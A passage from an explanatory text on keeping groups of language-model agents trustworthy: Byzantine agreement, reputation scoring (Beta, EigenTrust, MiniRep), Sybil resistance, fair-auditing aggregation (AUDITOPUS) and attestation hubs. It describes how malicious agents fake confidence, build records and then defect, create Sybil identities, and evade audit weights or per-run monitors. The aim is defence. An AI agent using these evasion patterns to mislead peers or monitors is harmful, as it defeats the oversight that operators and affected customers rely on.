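Over the ordinary internet, where delays are uncertain, the seven agents can therefore diagnose up to three bad members, but they can be sure of agreeing on what to do only if there are at most two.

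### Language models as voters

These thresholds hold for agents that follow a correct protocol. Small language models often fail to agree when their only protocol is a prompt. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. Any number was acceptable if one of the agents had started with it. Without any bad agents, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded. The model with 14 billion weights succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs, and the one with 8 billion in 15.8 per cent. Merely mentioning in the prompt that bad agents might exist reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. Most failures were stalemates. When bad agents were present, they could prevent a decision but rarely caused a wrong one.

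Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents using a 3-billion-weight model, then added a filter written in ordinary code. The filter removes the f highest and f lowest numbers before an agent sees the others' numbers. In one set of ten trials with two bad agents, this raised the success rate from 10 to 100 per cent. It also helped when there were no bad agents. But the bad agents pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes, and Anand and Pappas note that a subtler attacker could stay within the honest range.

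Larger models would probably do better, but the seven companies don't need to rely on that, because ordinary software can run the agreement protocol and use the language model only for the agent's opinion.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

Agents may also want to improve their opinions by exchanging them, for example when they disagree about whether a consent form covers address checks. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, developed Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC) for questions with a definite answer. Each agent first answers alone and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. It then repeats four steps:

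1. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores each answer it receives, ignoring any confidence that the sender claims.
3. Among the answers that it scores below its own, it discards the F lowest.
4. It reconsiders its answer in light of the remaining ones and scores the result.

The network must be (F + 1)-robust, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Discarding F answers then can't split the network into isolated parts. The agents don't all have to be linked directly to each other, but if all seven are, the smaller of any two groups has at most three members, each with at least four neighbours outside the group, so the network supports F = 3.

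Lee and colleagues tested seven agents over six rounds. Most tests used four copies of a strong model, two of a weaker one, and one attacker. The last test in the table had four strong agents and three attackers. The attackers gave a weak model's answers and claimed complete confidence. For comparison, Lee and colleagues also tested CP-WBFT, an earlier method that weights answers by their senders' stated confidence. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy when all agents were connected, before and after the discussion.

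| Questions | Strong model | SAC | CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 school mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 78% | 81% → 50% |
| MATH-500, school mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 72% | 68% → 47% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 83% → 82% | 85% → 17% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% → 67% | 78% → 0% |
| HMMT-25, competition mathematics | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% → 93% | 100% → 10% |

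SAC limits the damage, but the strong agents usually did slightly worse than they had alone, so a strong agent has little reason to join the discussion. The weaker agents benefited more, improving from 42 to 55 per cent on MATH-500, for example.

The comparison also favours SAC, because false confidence corrupts the signal that CP-WBFT relies on. Lee and colleagues tested no other attack, such as a wrong answer written to persuade the agents scoring it. They warn that an overconfident agent can score correct answers too low and discard them. SAC also needs a fairly large number of model calls, with seven agents using 91 per question over six rounds.

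### Signing the same meaning in different words

Conventional protocols collect signatures on identical strings of bytes, but language-model agents may agree in substance and word their answers differently. For example, B might write "no consent for address checks" and C "the form covers fraud checks only". They could sign only the verdict "not covered", but the certificate would then not record their reasons.

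The protocol by Xu and colleagues is meant to certify the agents' reasons as well as their verdict. Each agent submits a verdict, a rationale and a list of evidence. The protocol takes the most common verdict and checks whether the rationales are close in meaning by comparing a language model's numerical representations of them. If at least 2f + 1 are close, the agents sign a digest of the verdict and a rounded average of those representations. Otherwise they may sign the verdict alone or abort.

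Xu and colleagues distinguish four guarantees: honest agents obtain the same digest, enough distinct agents signed it, the signed content is close to what honest signers wrote, and the verdict is the one most honest agents favoured. In one of their tests, only the fourth failed. Ten agents, two of them bad, had to decide whether the evidence supported a claim about the climate. Five honest agents found the evidence insufficient, three found that it supported the claim, and the two bad agents sided with the three. The tie-break rule favoured "support", and the five agents on that side were enough to certify the verdict.

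Xu and colleagues now require a lead of at least one vote, which prevents this attack. To guarantee that the verdict is the most common one among honest agents, the lead must exceed f. In their tests, requiring a lead of three votes cut the share of questions with a certified answer from 90 to 72 per cent. It fell to 64 per cent when the bad agents could read the honest answers before submitting their own. Our seven agents would get this guarantee automatically if they required five signatures, because five votes against two is a lead of three. Ten agents would need seven signatures, since five would not rule out an even split.

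Checking the rationales provided little protection. Xu and colleagues had attackers vote with the honest majority but give bad rationales, for instance by broadening a claim without saying so. When set to reject 5 per cent of honest rationales, the check caught 0 to 8 per cent of these attacks. The honest rationales differed more from each other than from the bad ones. Counting shared words caught 38 to 80 per cent of the attacks, although attackers who knew about this method could copy more of the honest agents' vocabulary. Word counts are also the same on every machine, whereas tiny rounding differences in the numerical representations can change the digest.

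### Certified but false

Even a verdict that most honest agents favour can be wrong. In 14 of Xu and colleagues' 50 tasks, the most common verdict among honest agents differed from the dataset's label. Some of these labels relied on facts missing from the agents' evidence, and no voting rule could have supplied them.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives a starker example, in which a properly authorised command deletes the only usable backup. A conventional agreement protocol can ensure that every machine carries out the command correctly. The protocol establishes which command the group has accepted, but somebody still has to check whether that command is safe.

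*The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) therefore counts agents that endorse the same falsehood in good faith separately from Byzantine ones. If up to f agents are Byzantine and up to e others make the same mistake, a certificate must require more than f + e signatures to guarantee that at least one signer is neither Byzantine nor mistaken. Our group requires five signatures and has two Byzantine members, so it can withstand two such mistakes. If A, B and C all misread the same consent form and F and G are Byzantine, they can certify that a customer consented when the customer did not. Requiring six signatures would prevent this, but the two Byzantine agents could then block every decision by refusing to sign.

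## Weighting reports by the reporter's record, and trust passed along a chain

A quorum of five signatures counts each signature equally, even if one signer is usually right about its peers and another rarely is. The seven agents could instead record how often each agent's reports turn out to be true and weight its new reports accordingly. Records also help with strangers, because A can ask B about an agent A has never dealt with.

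### From a record to a weight

Suppose B has made ten reports about its peers, and later checks confirmed eight and refuted two. The Beta reputation rule, which Jøsang and Ismail introduced in 2002, starts by treating every level of reliability as equally likely. After r confirmed and s refuted reports, the expected reliability is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

For B, this is 9/12, or 0.75. A newcomer starts at 0.5. A longer record in the same proportions, with 80 reports confirmed and 20 refuted, gives 0.79 and lowers the standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.04.

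B accuses C of leaking a record, which A had thought 10 per cent likely. If B is right 75 per cent of the time whether or not C leaked, the accusation is three times as likely if C leaked as if it didn't. A raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25 per cent. If E, whose reliability is 0.9, independently makes the same accusation, the odds rise ninefold and the probability reaches 75 per cent. If E clears C instead, the probability falls from 25 to 3.6 per cent.

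Multiplying odds this way is equivalent to a vote in which each reporter with reliability p has weight ln(p/(1 − p)). B's weight is 1.1 and E's is 2.2, so two reporters like B exactly balance one like E. A newcomer's weight is zero. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested the Beta rule on language models, made the weights proportional to p itself. That is simpler, but two newcomers then outvote E by 1.0 to 0.9, so G could overrule E by registering two new identities.

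An agent can also earn a good record without checking anything. If 95 of 100 agents comply and B clears all 100, its reliability is 96/102, or 0.94. A should record separately how often B accuses agents that leaked and how often it accuses agents that didn't. Here both rates are zero, so B's clearances carry no information.

Weighting reports by the reporter's record requires someone to establish which past reports were true, perhaps from signed logs or a customer's complaint. If the group treats the majority's verdict as the truth, an honest agent that contradicts a colluding majority will lose influence.

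A good record at one kind of task is weak evidence about another. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two agents competing for a security audit. The first is mainly a debugger. It has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92 per cent success rate, and ten audits that were checked only by automated scanners. The second has done 50 debugging jobs and 30 audits, and its audits had an 85 per cent success rate under expert review. An overall score would favour the first agent. The paper proposes keeping separate records for each kind of task and weighting each result by its age and how rigorously it was checked. It ranks checks by rigour but does not specify how much more an expert review should count than an automated test, and it reports no experiments.

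Records can go out of date too, for instance when B's company replaces its model. A can allow for this by multiplying the old counts by a factor λ before adding each new report. With λ = 0.8, B's reliability is 0.57 if the two refuted reports were its latest, and 0.80 if they were its first. But the weights of all past reports then add up to at most 1/(1 − λ) = 5, so even a perfect reporter's reliability can't exceed 6/7, or 0.86. A lie also loses over nine tenths of its weight after eleven more reports.

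### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

An expected reliability of 0.5 may mean that B was right in 500 of 1,000 reports, or that B has never reported anything. Subjective logic, another of Jøsang's methods, distinguishes the two cases. An opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. A record gives

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

B's ten reports give the opinion (0.67, 0.17, 0.17). To turn this into a probability, A adds part of the uncertainty to the belief. If A has no other information, it adds half, which results in 0.75 again.

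Suppose that A's opinion of B as a reporter is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and B's opinion of C's compliance is (0.9, 0, 0.1). A has never dealt with C, so it discounts B's opinion:

- b = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- d = 0.8 × 0 = 0
- u = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

A's derived opinion of C is (0.72, 0, 0.28). A's disbelief in B becomes uncertainty about C, because praise from an unreliable reporter isn't evidence that C breaks the rule. Belief shrinks quickly along a chain. With two more intermediaries between B and C, each trusted with a belief of 0.8, it falls to 0.46. The calculation requires A's opinion of B's reports, not of B's compliance.

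If D also vouches for C, A has to combine two opinions. Suppose that D's opinion, once discounted, is (0.72, 0, 0.28) as well. If B and D observed C on different occasions, their evidence adds up, and A can use cumulative fusion:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂), u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

This gives (0.84, 0, 0.16). If B and D rely on the same observations, A should use averaging fusion:

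b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂), u = 2u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

The result is (0.72, 0, 0.28), the same as from one of them alone.

A may not know which rule applies. Suppose only E observed C, and E told B and D, who each told A. If A treats the two opinions as independent, its uncertainty falls from 0.28 to 0.16 although nobody has observed anything new. With five such opinions, its uncertainty would fall to 0.07. B and D can prevent this by forwarding E's signed statement instead of their own summaries. A then sees the same signature twice, counts the statement once, and doesn't have to trust B and D to repeat it accurately.

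### EigenTrust

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, apply the same idea to a whole network at once. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, in which some computers handed out fake files. Each agent i subtracts its bad experiences with agent j from its good ones and sets any negative result to zero. It then scales its ratings c_ij so that they add up to 1. An agent's trust score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each weighted by the score of the agent that gave it. Since every score depends on the others, the algorithm starts with a guess and repeats

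t⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − a) Cᵀ t⁽ᵏ⁾ + a p

Here t is the list of scores, C is the table of ratings, p divides a fixed weight among pre-trusted agents, and a is the share of trust that returns to them at each step. An agent's score is the share of time that an inspector walking through the network would spend with it. At each step the inspector usually moves to an agent that the current one rates well, but with probability a jumps to a pre-trusted agent.

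In a network of four agents, A rates B 0.9 and F 0.1. F earned its 0.1 by once doing a job well. B rates only A, while F and G collude and rate only each other. With a = 0.2 and A as the only pre-trusted agent, the scores for (A, B, F, G) start at (1, 0, 0, 0), move to (0.20, 0.72, 0.08, 0) and then (0.78, 0.14, 0.02, 0.06), and settle at the values in the first row.

| Pre-trusted | A | B | F | G | Colluding pair's share |
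|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 19% |
| All four equally | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 58% |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 100% |

If a were zero, the inspector would eventually step from A to F and then move only between F and G, which would end up with all the trust. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted agents essential and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. No pre-trusted agent must belong to a colluding group. The pre-trusted agents are therefore a root of trust, even though the network's agents can share the computation by having several agents calculate each score and settling any differences by majority.

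In simulations, EigenTrust worked well against crude attacks. When 40 per cent of the agents colluded and always sent fake files, about 87 per cent of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10 per cent with it. Honest agents sent a bad file 5 per cent of the time.

In a network of 73 agents, 20 attackers did the most damage when they sent genuine files half the time, which made 28 per cent of all downloads fake. Attacks were more efficient when some attackers acted as spies, sending only genuine files and giving good ratings to their accomplices. With spies, the attackers got about 5,000 fake downloads for 500 genuine uploads, compared with about 2,500 when each attacker mixed genuine and fake files. Spies violate Kamvar and colleagues' assumption that agents honest about their files would probably be honest in their ratings. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues also found that EigenTrust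 performs poorly against an attack organised by two kinds of malicious agents.

The scores are also relative. If two agents have equal scores, both may be excellent or both mediocre. A zero rating may mean a bad experience or none at all. A can use EigenTrust to choose between two partners, but not to estimate the chance that either obeys the consent rule.

### Which scoring rules resist Sybil identities

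Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that an attacker can exploit any symmetric reputation rule by adding identities. Traupman explains that a rule is symmetric if renaming the agents leaves the scores unchanged, so that only the pattern of ratings matters.

Suppose A has the highest score among our seven agents. G creates seven new identities and makes them rate each other exactly as the seven real agents do. The network now has two identical halves, so a symmetric rule must give G's copy of A the same score as A. G therefore controls an identity tied for first place. The argument works for a network of any size and for any symmetric rule, except a useless one that gives everyone the same score.

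A plain average of all feedback, like the one built into ERC-8004, is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust if it trusts all agents equally at the start. To escape the result, a rule has to treat some agent as special. One option is to calculate scores from the viewpoint of the agent that will use them. Suppose that A trusts B up to 5 units, B trusts G up to 2, and no other honest agent trusts G. Under a maximum-flow rule, an agent's score is the amount of trust that can flow to it from A. However much G's identities praise each other, none can score more than 2, because all trust from A has to reach them through the link from B to G.

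This limit applies to each identity separately. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that the total over all the identities can still grow without limit. If G has 100 identities with a score of 2 each, A would be wrong to add up their votes. A can avoid this by calculating a single flow to all voters together, so that G's identities share the 2 units.

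Treating some agents as special isn't always enough. Stannat and colleagues note that an attacker can still manipulate personalised PageRank, a close relative of EigenTrust, by adding one identity and exchanging heavy ratings with it. In the four-agent example, F would score 0.04 if it had no accomplice and rated only A. By creating G, F raises its own score to 0.10 and gains another 0.08 for G.

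Seuken and Parkes published a related argument in 2011, which Stannat and colleagues revisit. Suppose A rewards agents that have helped it and agents that have helped its helpers. G once worked for A. If E then works for G, A gives E a good score. But G could create an identity that falsely claims to have done the same work, and if scores don't depend on names, A must give it the same score. The new identity can then obtain services without having worked for anyone. Stannat and colleagues object that this leaves out the real work G did for A. They ask instead whether an attacker's gain can grow without limit relative to its real contribution, and show that the original three assumptions don't make such an attack inevitable.

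Scores also differ when each agent calculates them from its own viewpoint. A may trust G while B does not, which is fine when each chooses its own partners. But if the seven agents want to expel G, they need to agree on whose scores count.

### When A hires B and B hires C

Trust also passes along a chain when agents delegate work. If A hires B and B hires C, A can weight B's report on C by B's reliability as a monitor. If B instead forwards C's signed evidence, A can check it directly, but B has to reveal whom it hired.

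Tomašev and colleagues are particularly concerned about responsibility in such chains. From research on human organisations they borrow the term "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. For example, A asks B to clean up a list of addresses. B passes the list to C without mentioning consent, and C sends the records to an outside address checker. A didn't ask anyone to send records out, B didn't send any itself, and C followed its instructions. All three helped break the consent rule, but each can blame another. In a longer chain, a small misunderstanding can spread further before any agent questions it.

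Tomašev and colleagues mainly propose contract-first decomposition, under which an agent delegates a task only if somebody can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective to verify, or verifying it would take too many resources, the agent divides the task into smaller ones until available methods, such as automated tests or formal proofs, can check each part. The agents also agree in advance on roles, access to data, how often to report progress, and penalties for a breach. For irreversible actions, such as sending an email, Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter limits on liability and authority. They also say agents should challenge ambiguous requests or ask a human, even when those requests trigger no safety filter.

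In the example, the contract between B and C could require a signed consent form for every record C sends out. A could then check the forms without judging B's character. If the work can't be divided into verifiable parts, A would still have to rely on B's and C's track records.

### MiniRep: weighting language models

Zhang and colleagues designed MiniRep for groups of language models that answer the same question and combine their answers. They give an example in which seven agents correctly locate the centre of a circle at (3, −1), while three malicious agents with excellent records answer (3, 1). If past records alone determine the weights, the three may win. MiniRep therefore also assesses the current answers:

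1. It scores each answer by its agreement with the others, counting copies of the same model as one source, and by a small language model's estimate of whether it is correct. A tiny neural network looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everyone agrees.
2. It multiplies each agent's historical weight by exp(3(q − m) − 8ρ), where q is the quality of the answer, m the median quality, and ρ a risk score. Suspicious agents lose further weight.
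3. It caps the combined weight of agents that use the same model. Three equally weighted copies count at most 1.11 times as much as one.
4. It selects seven of the ten agents, combines their answers, and updates everyone's record.

Zhang and colleagues used 100 tasks from each of three datasets, with three of the ten agents malicious. They varied the attack, the mix of models, and which agents were malicious. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, without and with an attack.

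| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Labelling emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 59.3 → 43.8 | 79.5 → 51.8 | 18.5 → 10.7 |
| Beta | 55.3 → 54.4 | 76.8 → 73.9 | 21.5 → 19.6 |
| EigenTrust, no pre-trusted agents | 56.0 → 42.0 | 76.5 → 77.9 | 17.8 → 12.4 |
| MiniRep | 66.8 → 62.0 | 77.8 → 78.2 | 21.8 → 21.2 |

The simple Beta rule already prevented most of the damage, although it did slightly worse than equal votes on mathematics and programming when nobody attacked. MiniRep's clearest advantage was in mathematics, but even there Beta did slightly better when all the agents used weak models. We can learn little about the original algorithm from the EigenTrust figures, because this version had no pre-trusted agents and used a shared quality estimate instead of the agents' ratings of each other.

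MiniRep seems to work mainly by reducing the weight of poor answers rather than by catching attackers. Its detector flagged only about a third of malicious answers in mathematics and a tenth in programming. The detector could flag at most 30 per cent of agents for suspicious answers, exactly the share that were malicious. MiniRep used the small model's assessments both before and after each decision, whereas the other methods could use them only afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did not test how much each component contributed.

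If the seven companies used MiniRep to interpret consent forms, the small model that scores the answers would become a root of trust. Its mistakes would affect both the current decision and the agents' records. MiniRep also needs lasting identities and an accurate list of which agents run the same model.

### Agents that build a good record and then defect

A reporter can earn a high reliability score by telling the truth and then start lying. Under the Beta rule without forgetting, an agent with 98 confirmed reports and none refuted has a reliability of 0.99. It can then make 98 false reports before its reliability falls to 0.5. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.8, four false reports bring its reliability below 0.5, but the agent can also recover after a few true ones.

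MiniRep makes it easier to lose a good record than to regain one. Its measure of recent quality moves 30 per cent of the way towards a worse result, but only 8 per cent of the way towards a better one. An agent with a score of 0.9 that gives one worthless answer falls to 0.63 and needs 16 perfect answers to get back to 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues tested agents that behaved honestly for 30 tasks and attacked on the remaining 70. In one programming test, in which the attackers used the strongest models, accuracy was 45 per cent with equal votes, 51 per cent with TrueSkill (a rating system for game players), 75 per cent with Beta and 81 per cent with MiniRep. Across eight tests of this attack and a variant in which only some of the malicious agents attacked at a time, MiniRep beat the best alternative five times, tied twice and lost once.

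An attacker that rarely misbehaves is harder to stop. Kamvar and colleagues describe an agent that sends a virus once in every 100 files and acknowledge that EigenTrust doesn't address this attack. Under the Beta rule, 99 confirmed reports and one refuted report still give a reliability of 0.98. G could earn such a record with truthful reports about trivial matters and use its one lie to get a rival expelled. Other agents couldn't predict the lie from G's record. Fines that grow with each false report would make the lie more expensive, but G may still gain more than it loses.

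The group can also limit how much harm one agent can do before the others find out. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol that limits the damage from each malicious user. This limit is useful only if one party can't join under many identities.

A simpler precaution is to cap the reliability a reporter can earn from its record. If A puts the chance that C leaked at 10 per cent, an accusation from a reporter with a reliability of 0.99 raises it to 92 per cent. With a cap of 0.9, the same accusation raises it only to 50 per cent, so A would need another reporter or a signed log before acting against C. The cap also makes honest reporters with long records less useful, since A must seek further evidence even when they are right.

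## Combining evidence that covers different parts of the behaviour

Weighting reports by reliability helps when reports about the same act conflict. Reports about different acts or conditions rarely conflict, so a false one can change the result without contradicting any of the others.

### Averages, sums and invented transfers

Suppose A, B and C each check a different part of D's transfers to outside services. A finds 2 breaches of the consent rule in 10 transfers, B finds 1 in 100, and C finds 10 in 1,000. The average of the three rates is 7.3 per cent. Adding the counts gives 13 breaches in 1,110 transfers, or 1.2 per cent. The combined rate is the better estimate of how often D breaks the rule, because the average gives A's ten transfers as much influence as C's thousand. But it is reliable only if the agents count no transfer twice and the transfers they checked resemble the rest.

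The sum is also easy to falsify. If G reports 10,000 invented transfers without a breach, the rate falls to 0.12 per cent. If the group counts at most 1,000 transfers from each agent, G can lower the rate only to 0.62 per cent, but the cap would also discard real evidence from any honest agent that checked more.

The median, which takes the middle value, and the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging, are common defences against extreme reports. Both can discard the most important evidence, because they treat an honest report of unusual data the same way as a false one. Suppose A, B, C, E and F each check 100 of D's transfers. E's customers signed an older consent form that D misreads, so E finds 30 breaches, while the others find one each. The overall breach rate is 6.8 per cent, but the median is 1 per cent, and so is the mean without the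 highest and lowest reports.

### AUDITOPUS

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) addresses this problem with a method called AUDITOPUS. Several auditors, such as hospitals or employers, each use their own confidential cases to test whether a language model treats two groups of people equally. If the model gives a positive decision in x₁ of n₁ cases from group 1 and x₂ of n₂ from group 2, the measure is x₁/n₁ − x₂/n₂. The model passes if this difference is between −0.05 and 0.05.

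Averaging the auditors' differences can even give the wrong sign. Suppose one auditor counts 80 positive decisions in 100 cases from group 1 and 9 in 10 from group 2, while another counts 1 in 10 from group 1 and 20 in 100 from group 2. Both find that group 1's rate is 10 percentage points lower. But their combined counts are 81 in 110 for group 1 and 29 in 110 for group 2, so group 1's overall rate is about 47 points higher. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. AUDITOPUS adds the auditors' counts because the measure concerns everyone the model serves.

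Biswas and colleagues first showed that a few liars can distort a simple sum of auditors' counts. A model flagged 20.8 per cent of comments mentioning Christians as toxic and 43.6 per cent of those mentioning Muslims, a difference of −0.228. Twenty honest auditors each reported their counts once. Two liars were enough to make the model pass, and a third pushed the estimated difference above zero. Each liar reported as many comments as the honest auditor with the most, and claimed that all of them mentioned Muslims and that the model had flagged none. An honest auditor could have had such data, so the liars could not be identified from any single report.

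AUDITOPUS therefore works in rounds:

1. Each auditor draws 300 new cases at random from its private set and submits them to the model.
2. It adds the results to its running counts, signs the counts and the round number, and sends them to its neighbours, who pass them on. The cases themselves stay private.
3. Each recipient works out what every auditor has added since its last report and compares this with the same auditor's earlier counts. It checks the share of cases from group 1 and the rate of positive decisions in each group.
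4. It takes the largest of the three deviations, S, measured in standard deviations and capped at 8, and gives the new counts a weight of 1/(1 + S)². An auditor's first report has full weight.
5. It adds up the weighted counts and calculates the difference between the groups.

If an auditor with a past positive rate of p reports s positive decisions in m cases, its deviation is (s − mp)/√(mp(1 − p)). An attacker with a past rate of one half that reports 150 positive decisions in 150 cases is about 12 standard deviations from its own past. With the cap, its new counts get a weight of 1/81. An honest auditor that is one standard deviation off gets a weight of 1/4. The method doesn't penalise auditors for having unusual cases, because it compares each auditor only with its own past.

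Fixing the number of cases per round isn't enough without the weights. In the test with comments about Christians and Muslims, one liar still brought the unweighted estimate into the passing range after about 80 per cent of the rounds, and three did so after about 10 per cent.

The table shows how often, in per cent, an unfair model passed when 1 to 19 liars joined 20 honest auditors. The model looked for toxic comments in one dataset and guessed people's occupations from short biographies in the other.

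| Test | True difference | No defence | Median | Trimmed mean | AUDITOPUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, very unfair | −0.272 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Biographies, moderately unfair | −0.148 | 97 | 46 | 71 | 0 |
| Biographies, nearly fair | −0.063 | 100 | 20 | 53 | 9 |
| Comments, very unfair | −0.228 | 95 | 42 | 63 | 0 |
| Comments, moderately unfair | −0.190 | 99 | 33 | 35 | 0 |
| Comments, nearly fair | −0.060 | 97 | 68 | 80 | 78 |

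On the biographies, AUDITOPUS reduced the average error by 78 per cent, from 0.158 to 0.034. Its error was 75 per cent lower than the median's and 62 per cent lower than the trimmed mean's. Even when 49 per cent of the auditors were liars, no moderately or very unfair model passed. The median's good result in the first row is misleading, because the attack mostly pushed its estimate the wrong way, making the model look even less fair than it was.

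AUDITOPUS did badly in the last test, where the true difference was only 0.01 outside the passing range. The model passed in half the runs even when nobody lied. AUDITOPUS gave somewhat less weight to honest auditors whose counts varied by chance, and this alone shifted the estimate by about 0.01.

The method also assumes that the group has approved every auditor's identity, that liars don't coordinate, and that the model's provider treats test cases like ordinary requests. The liars in these tests kept adjusting their counts to cancel the honest ones, and the weights detect that kind of adjustment. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that consistent attackers can evade checks based on past behaviour, but argue that such attackers can't adapt to the honest reports. However, a liar covering for D wouldn't need to adapt, because G could report 300 transfers and no breaches in every round. G's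 weight would then approach 1, while honest agents kept losing some of theirs to chance.

The weights could also suppress a real alarm. If B has found breaches in 1 per cent of D's transfers for months and then finds them in 30 of 300, B's new report is almost 16 standard deviations from its past reports and gets a weight of 1/81. Biswas and colleagues audited fixed models, but agents can change, so the seven companies should investigate such a jump before they discount it.

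### When every condition must hold

When a rule has several conditions, adding up the evidence doesn't work, because every condition must be met. Before D may send a record to the address checker, the customer must have consented, the consent must still be valid, and it must name that service. If the customer has withdrawn consent, D may not send the record, even if ten attestations confirm that the customer once signed a form.

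*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a system in which agents plan freely but can't carry out high-risk actions on their own authority. An agent first declares the action to a hub, which issues a random identifier and lists the required attestations. The agent collects them from separate sources, each of which checks one condition and signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time. The hub then verifies the signatures and applies a fixed rule. It refuses the action if any attestation is missing, expired or made for another request. To release software, for example, an agent must show that the tests passed, at least two reviewers approved, and a scan found no serious vulnerabilities.

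In our example, A would attest to the customer's consent and another source would confirm the recipient. The identifier would stop D from using one customer's consent to send another customer's record. If attestations expired after five minutes, D could still send a customer's record for up to five minutes after the customer withdrew consent. The hub is a trusted party. The address checker could take over the hub's role if it joined the scheme.

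When every condition is required, the result is at most as reliable as the weakest attestation. Suppose three attestations are correct with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.70. Their average is 0.89, but the chance that all three are correct is 0.69 if their errors are independent, and at most 0.70 if they are not. An attacker can do more damage by targeting the weakest source. Salfeld-Nebgen notes that one compromised source undermines the condition it covers.

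The group can strengthen a weak item by requiring two sources to confirm it. If each source independently confirms one invalid consent in ten, both will confirm the same invalid consent one time in a hundred. However, each added source can also block legitimate actions. If each wrongly refuses or fails to answer 2 per cent of the time, again independently, requiring three sources blocks 5.9 per cent of legitimate requests, and requiring ten blocks 18 per cent.

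In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply the weakest-link argument to whole audits. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how far the auditor and the audited system share components, and how well the evidence resists tampering. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an audit by a regulator-appointed auditor still gets 0 if it relies on the agent's own account of its actions.

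They compared this rule with others for all 64 combinations of grades, using assumed detection rates. Averaging the grades overstated the assurance against the worst type of fault in 92 per cent of combinations, while taking the minimum did so in 27 per cent. Multiplying the grades overstated it in only 16 per cent, but understated it more often than taking the minimum did. Taking the minimum also makes sense only if a 2 on one scale means about as much as a 2 on another, which nobody has established.

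### Seven compliant agents and a broken limit

Even if all seven agents attest truthfully, their attestations may not show whether the group kept to the daily limit of 100 records. If each attests that it sent out at most 20 records today, the group could have sent 140 or only 60.

In *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, Wu and Gong (2026) prove that no check confined to one agent's own data can reliably detect such violations. In their main example, a research agent logs a bug fix in a secret project called Titan, and a marketing agent that doesn't know the name is secret mentions it in an email to customers. In tests where each agent knew only its own department's policies, eight leading models committed violations in 14 to 98 per cent of cases.

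Joint rules about outcomes can fail in the same way. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes lending agents that lower an applicant's score when the credit history leaves more uncertainty. Each agent passes a local check that equal scores lead to equal decisions. For example, two groups might be equally creditworthy, with creditworthiness spread evenly from 50 to 100, but the first has long credit histories and the second has short ones. If the agents subtract 5 points for a long history and 15 for a short one, and approve scores of at least 70, they approve 50 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second.

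Answers that are harmless separately can also reveal private information when combined. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example in which one agent links customer numbers to names, another links them to purchases, and a third has insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. In 119 constructed scenarios, agents that reasoned separately, without special defences, blocked as few as 31 to 39 per cent of sensitive requests, depending on the model. When the agents shared a record of earlier questions and answers and any one of them could refuse, they blocked 86 to 90 per cent and still completed 66 to 70 per cent of the harmless tasks. But sharing these records gives each agent information about the others' customers.

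In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested an agent whose disclosures were each permitted but could together exceed what the user had consented to. The combined disclosures exceeded that consent in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's task made no measurable difference, while one that tracked the combined disclosures prevented every violation.

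Some violations don't show up even in a complete record of one run. In another of their examples, a scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday when the user has an ordinary meeting on Monday, but Wednesday when that meeting is a confidential interview. Either offer is fine by itself, and only a comparison of the two runs shows that the secret affected the answer. Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this type. Even if an agent supplies a complete and truthful log of every run, someone still has to compare the logs to find these violations.

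### Adding up secret counts

To check the daily limit, the group needs an exact count from every agent. The counts must cover the same day by the same clock, and each record must be counted only once. Companies may not want competitors to see their counts, but secure summation lets them calculate the total without revealing the individual counts.

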